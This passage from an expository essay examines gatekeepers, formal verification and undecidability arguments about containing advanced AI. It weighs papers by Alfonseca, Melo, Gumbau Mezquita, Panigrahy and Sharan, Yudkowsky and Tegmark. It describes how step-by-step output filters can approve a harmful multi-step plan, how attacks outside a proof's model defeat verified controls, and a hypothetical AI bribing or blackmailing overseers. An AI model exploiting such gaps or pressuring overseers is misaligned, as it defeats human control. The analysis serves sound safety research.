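The fallback must keep the system safe starting from any state that the gatekeeper allows, for as long as it may have to stay in control. Stopping is enough for the vehicle in front of the wall, but an aircraft needs a fallback that can fly and land. The fallback must also work when the unverified part fails, so it cannot share a processor that the network could overload unless something like a verified kernel keeps them apart. Every action must pass through the gatekeeper before it reaches the outside world.

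For a software agent, the fallback is usually to refuse the action, and how well that works depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A gatekeeper in front of a DNA synthesis machine could allow only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The board would then have to predict what each sequence does, and the machine couldn't make anything new until the board had examined it. If the agent tries to run a program, the gatekeeper can require a proof of safety, accept only programs written in a restricted language, or confine the program to a partition without access to anything valuable. Like the eBPF verifier, it will block some safe programs. If the agent tries to send a message to a person, the gatekeeper would need a model of how that person will react, and nobody has one that could support a proof.

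Refusal is not always safe either. Suppose an agent transfers money by withdrawing it from one account and then depositing it in another. If the gatekeeper approves the withdrawal but refuses the deposit, the money is missing from both accounts. The designer has to make the transfer a single action, or prove that the gatekeeper can always reverse the withdrawal.

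## The dispute over undecidability and provably safe AI

A gatekeeper lets people use a neural network without proving anything about the network itself. Some researchers argue from the halting theorem that no control of this kind can work on a sufficiently capable AI. Others want to allow only AI that comes with a proof of safety.

### Reducing halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, consider a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Their paper attracted wide press coverage when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2021. They suppose that somebody has a procedure HARM(R, D), which always determines whether program R will harm people when its input is D, the state of the world. For any Turing machine T and input I, they then write:

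```
program HALTHARM(T, I):
    run T on I
    HARM_HUMANS
```

HARM_HUMANS is a routine that harms people and takes finite time. T runs in isolation and cannot harm anyone, so HALTHARM does harm if and only if T halts on I. HARM therefore cannot exist, for the same reason as LEAKS, the tool that was supposed to detect every program that sends out the secret key.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine, that its input from the world may contain any program, and that it can carry out HARM_HUMANS. Under these assumptions, no procedure can determine, for every state of the world, whether this one machine will do harm. Knowing the machine's code does not help, because the arbitrary program is in the input, as it was for AGENT.

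This is correct, but it does not show that people cannot contain such a machine. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a strategy that stops the machine whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise, so a gatekeeper must be both sound and complete. A gatekeeper that blocks every action it cannot prove harmless does not meet their definition, but it protects people just as well. The theorem implies only that it will sometimes block a harmless action.

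The proof also relies on a form of containment. T can be any program, even a superintelligent one, but Alfonseca and colleagues treat it as harmless because it has no access to the outside world. They would object that complete isolation gives up the machine's benefits, and they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even a narrow channel of communication is risky. The objection is serious, but it concerns what people might do after reading the machine's messages, which computability theory does not address.

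They dismiss formal verification, saying it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. They argue that a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change needs a general-purpose language and the state of the world as its input. But seL4's developers wrote it in a general-purpose language, and its proofs hold regardless of which programs run on it.

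Alfonseca and colleagues also point to the busy beaver problem. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 five-state machines would halt, and they thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with vastly more states, would be harder to judge. The five-state problem has since been solved, and a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to judge. Nobody has settled whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts, but seL4, which has thousands of lines of code, has been proved to meet its specification.

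### The reply from Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge responded within weeks of the press coverage. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, developers need to predict the behaviour of only the AI they are building. They could also avoid the key assumption by building an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

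The logic of this reply is sound, but it makes the engineering seem easier than it is. CSER claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". Antihydra may be a counterexample, since it turned up in a routine search and nobody has been able to predict its outcome. Giving up arbitrary programs is also a large sacrifice, because much of the usefulness of today's AI agents comes from their ability to write and run new programs. Partitions and proof checks can preserve some of that ability. CSER concedes that an AI's behaviour may be hard to predict in practice even if nothing prevents it in principle.

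### Models that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI and propose building safe ones from parts already proven safe. They assume that developers have a judge, a program that reads an AI's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. An AI is aligned, in their sense, if the judge accepts its output for every input. Developers would start with a few components that have this property and combine them only by operations that preserve it.

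Such operations are easy to find for halting, since running one halting program after another gives a halting program. They are harder to find for safety, because connecting two safe programs can produce an unsafe one. For example, if one program hands a secret key to its caller but sends nothing over the network, and another has no key but sends whatever it receives, the two leak the key when connected. Melo and colleagues give a modest worked example, a cat detector whose last step forces its output to lie between 0 and 1. They leave language models for later work.

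Melo and colleagues also claim that if an AI always halts, its alignment becomes decidable. This is true in the case they work through. An ordinary neural network always halts, and if its input has L bits, one can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and give each result to the judge. But this method requires a limit on the input's length as well as halting. The LOOP program WITHIN halts on every input, and no algorithm can decide for all programs of that kind whether they always return 0. The paper's general claim omits the limit, as does the title of the version in *Scientific Reports* (2025), *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

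With the limit, the claim is true but of little practical use. A prompt of a thousand characters, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with 2,409 digits. Melo and colleagues recommend keeping the check to about 2⁸⁰ steps, which they call tractable. At a billion steps a second, such a check would take 38 million years.

Their most practical idea doesn't require verifying the model. A filter shows each output to the judge and replaces any rejected output with a fixed answer that the judge accepts. This filter is a gatekeeper. Halting matters because the judge needs a finished output, and a time limit is enough to ensure that. If an agent calls the model repeatedly, a judge that sees one output at a time may approve every step of a harmful plan. Melo and colleagues recognise that their guarantee fails for such loops. They suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final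 state but, as with AGENT, stopping doesn't make the earlier steps acceptable.

### From one computer to all finite computers

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting AI to finite machines that halt does not solve the problem. AGI means an AI with general abilities like a person's, which he takes to include running any program and rewriting itself without restriction.

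His first argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations among them, such as a network of machines. The proof describes a table with a row for each step of a Turing machine M and a column for each square of its tape. The first row shows the start, each later row follows from the one above by M's rules, and some row shows M halting. A finite table can fit this description if and only if M halts, so the statement "this is not a record of M halting" is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that listed all the statements true in every finite structure would therefore eventually identify every machine that never halts. Running the machines would identify those that do halt, so the two procedures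 together would solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite structure is safe. But he thinks an AGI needs a guarantee that covers all such structures, because nobody knows which one it will turn itself into next.

This does not follow for a single deployed system. If its computer has n bits of memory, including those that store the AI's code, the computer has 2ⁿ possible states. An AI that rewrites its code changes some of those bits, which moves the computer to another of these states. A search through all of them, allowing for every input at each step, therefore covers every version of the AI that fits in the computer. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant if the AI can keep adding hardware and its developers want one guarantee for every size. Even then, the theorem does not rule out a proof for a particular design. For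 example, engineers use Ivy to prove their protocols safe for any number of machines.

His point about how much computation the search takes is stronger. Chess has a finite number of positions, about 10⁴⁴, so the best move in each is decidable, but no computer could search them all. He shows that checking a fixed system can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case. This is an obstacle for anyone who must check a finished AI that nobody designed for verification, though he notes that not every specification is that hard to check.

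### An AI that rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita's second argument concerns programs that modify themselves. He represents self-modification by a rule that computes the next version of a program from the current one, and he considers rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He proves that, under some further conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the current and next versions are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

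He concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. His example contradicts this. In it, "safe" means that a program halts on every input, and the rule changes each program so that it runs forever on every input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe, which his conclusion assumes we know.

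The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose the current version only prints the text of a program P, and the rule produces a version that runs P and then sends the secret key. The current version is safe, but the next one is safe if and only if P never halts.

Engineers can choose a better rule by giving the system a proof checker that it cannot modify. A new version can run and replace the old one only after the checker accepts a proof that the new version is safe. If the theory behind the proofs is sound, this rule never replaces a safe program with an unsafe one, so Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not apply to it. He grants that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but notes that this also limits the system's ability to improve. The proof requirement does limit it, because the checker will reject some safe improvements that have no proof.

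He also claims that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. A simple program is a counterexample to the first claim. Suppose version n prints the number n and then replaces itself with version n + 1. The program's behaviour never stops changing, but a short proof by induction shows that no version sends the secret key.

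In his view, having one AI supervise another does not help. A supervisor that can judge a general AI must itself be general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This worry is reasonable if the supervisor has to understand the AI, but a proof checker only has to confirm the steps of a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one that takes 300 lines of Python. People can inspect a program that short themselves, so the chain of supervisors can stop there.

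Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a verifier that observes a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs can always miss a violation on an input it did not observe. This is a good argument against relying on tests. He is wrong to extend it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, because a verifier can also read the program's text. For example, the proof for Euclid's algorithm takes half a page and covers infinitely many inputs.

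### The Löbian obstacle

In the design with a fixed checker, people decide whether the checker's theory is sound. A harder problem arises if the AI itself must establish that its successors will be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Suppose that an AI acts only when it can prove, in a theory T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule, and it reasons as follows:

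1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The AI can prove the first line by examining the successor's code. T cannot prove the second line in general, even though it looks obvious. The logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T also proves S. So if T could prove the second line for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones.

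Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", and add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove S. It therefore proves its own consistency, because any contradiction derived from "S is false" would give a proof of S in T. By Gödel's theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So adding "S is false" to T leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves S.

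The AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory if T proves that the weaker theory is right about safety. But each generation then has to use a weaker theory than the one before. For example, ZF can be extended with five axioms, added one at a time, each stating that whatever the theory before it proves safe is safe. An AI that starts with all five can approve a successor with four, and the fifth successor has only ZF. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored several ways around the obstacle but did not claim to have fully solved it.

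For many safety requirements, engineers can avoid the obstacle by proving less about each version. They can require a proof in T that the new version will not send the secret key while it is running, and that it will hand over control only through the checker. Neither part of the proof has to show that T is sound. People can then reason outside T that if T is sound, every version in the chain is safe. Users of seL4 likewise rely on the soundness of Isabelle's logic without requiring the kernel to prove it.

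This works for a requirement that each version can meet by itself. The obstacle remains for an AI that has to prove that a plan will succeed when its distant successors carry it out, because the AI still needs to trust their reasoning.

### A program that a trusted verifier cannot judge

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". They call it trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

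The simplest version of the proof uses an AI called A that always answers when someone asks whether a program halts. Consider this program:

```
program G:
    if A(G) = "halts": loop forever
    else: stop
```

If A answered "halts", G would run forever and the answer would be false. So if A never gives a false answer, it does not answer "halts", and G halts. Anyone who trusts A's answers can therefore prove that G halts, even though A cannot give that answer.

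G is almost the same as Q, the program that defeats any proposed halting decider. The new part is the comparison with people, which depends on their assumption that A never makes a false claim. A is not allowed to use that assumption. If developers add it to A, they get a new system that can solve G. That system fails on a new program built from it, just as ZF with an added consistency axiom cannot settle its own version of SEARCH. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge this and do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

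In this theorem, "safe" describes a system's answers, not its effects on people. In the 2026 version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". They also extended the result from halting to other properties, including whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful.

The problem remains even when the question is only whether a program halts within a fixed number of steps. If an analyzer A is accurate, then for any number of steps N there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within N steps, but A must answer "don't know" about it unless A itself runs for almost N steps. Allowing A to give probabilities does not remove the problem either. If A's probabilities are right to within 0.25 whenever it gives them, there is a program that provably halts with a probability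 of at least 99 percent, but on which A always abstains.

These are worst cases, as Panigrahy and Sharan point out, and a system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. An AI that answers "don't know" about G has done nothing dangerous. The theorem does rule out a verified AI that matches people on every problem. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might encounter such problems in practice because programs could call the AI that is judging them. Although programs now commonly call AI models, it is unusual for a program to then do the opposite of what the model predicts.

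### Running only AI with a proof

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, propose that society refuse to run AI without a proof of safety, which none of these theorems prevents. AI would discover new algorithms and knowledge, then write them as ordinary programs with proofs. People would write the specifications, with help from AI. Computer chips would run only programs accompanied by a proof that they meet the required specification, so the rule would apply to criminals as well as careful companies.

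Tegmark and Omohundro describe a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and release it from drones. They want safeguards at every stage. The design program would produce only designs that are provably safe for people, and the chips, DNA synthesis machines and drones would each require a proof before operating. The rules would be designed so that small groups of people could not override them, because an AI might bribe or blackmail those people. A further set of verified rules, such as a voting procedure, would control any changes.

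Their answer to undecidability is to design the system so that a proof is possible, as seL4's developers did. They note that programmers already have coding practices that make verification easier, and call for similar methods in hardware, which they name "design for transparency". For example, sensors should be able to detect any dangerous change to a device's physical structure.

The proposal would not verify today's language models directly. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider "far too messy" inside to verify easily. They argue that neural networks are valuable because they learn well, and that ordinary code could run what a network has learned just as efficiently. Either the network would write out its knowledge as code, or another AI would extract that knowledge by studying the weights, an approach called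 mechanistic interpretability. They concede that the first method may need an AI already as capable as a person, which some researchers think would be too late.

This conversion is the least tested part of the plan. Nobody has turned a modern language model into ordinary code that does the same job. Even a successful conversion would not supply a missing specification, such as a definition of a stop sign.

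### What a missing proof tells an attacker

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. By this theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. Since computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find a way to do so.

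The completeness theorem does not support this inference. If a statement has no proof, the theorem provides some structure in which the axioms are true and the statement is false, but this structure need not match the real computer. For example, if ZF is consistent, then SEARCH, the program that looks for a contradiction in ZF, never halts on a real computer, and no attacker, however intelligent, can make it halt. But in that case ZF also cannot prove that SEARCH runs forever, so the axioms have a model in which SEARCH halts after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary whole number.

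The finite number of states gives a better argument. If a computer has finite memory and a complete description, a list of all the states it can reach proves any true claim that it never enters a bad one. If no such proof exists, the computer can reach a bad state. But nobody could write down that list for a laptop, so developers who have failed to find a proof do not know whether the system is unsafe or merely hard to prove safe. An attacker searching for a violation may also fail because there are too many states to check.

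A proof does not rule out attacks that its model omits, such as Rowhammer. Tegmark and Omohundro know that hardware is a weak point, and their list of research problems includes proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack. They would also have to bound how much each device differs from its mathematical description.

The weaker remaining claim is still important because tests can reveal faults in a system but cannot rule them out. People facing a very capable opponent would have good reason to want more than a record of passed tests.

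### Who defines harm

A proof that an AI is safe requires a definition of harm, and researchers on both sides of the undecidability dispute have mostly assumed that one exists. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose, as a best case, that people can write perfectly reliable safety rules in a precise language. Melo and colleagues assume that developers have the judge, and admit that defining it is the main difficulty in applying their filter.

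Tegmark and Omohundro reply that researchers can work on provable safety without first formalizing "Don't harm humans", since many useful properties are easy to specify. Their examples include programs that expire on a set date, devices that work only in a permitted area, and chips that stop unless a regulator keeps sending them digital tokens. They also consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. That specification would prevent many attacks, but it would not stop a thief from logging in with a stolen password, because the password is still valid.

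The easy properties do not cover the whole proposal. A program that designs molecules and releases only those that are "provably safe for humans" needs the kind of definition that Tegmark and Omohundro say can wait. The proof would also need a model of the human body.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the approach fails when it has to model the physical world. Proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the two. He thinks models of the most worrying threats would need far more detail about biology and society than anyone can supply. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, has also objected that people cannot specify harm or model the world well enough for the proofs to achieve what their supporters hope.

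Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the programme does not depend on a complete model of the world or a definition of everything people value. Developers can begin with an AI that has a limited task and specify the harms that matter for that task. Their models can leave out detail and allow for uncertainty.

Her reply is convincing for systems like the vehicle in front of the wall, which needs only a simple model and specification. It is less convincing for DNA synthesis. An engineer could specify that a synthesis machine must never make any sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, and prove that it complies. The specification is precise and the machine remains useful, but the proof does not cover a new pathogen missing from the list, and people fear that a very capable AI might design one.

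Probabilities can express some of this uncertainty. Tegmark and Omohundro want tools to prove that the probability of a bad outcome is below a set limit, and Ammann also accepts guarantees weaker than certainty. But a probability calculated within a model does not include the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose engineers prove that, according to their model, an AI has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. If they think there is a one percent chance that the model leaves out an important cause of disasters, they can conclude only that the overall risk is below about one percent.
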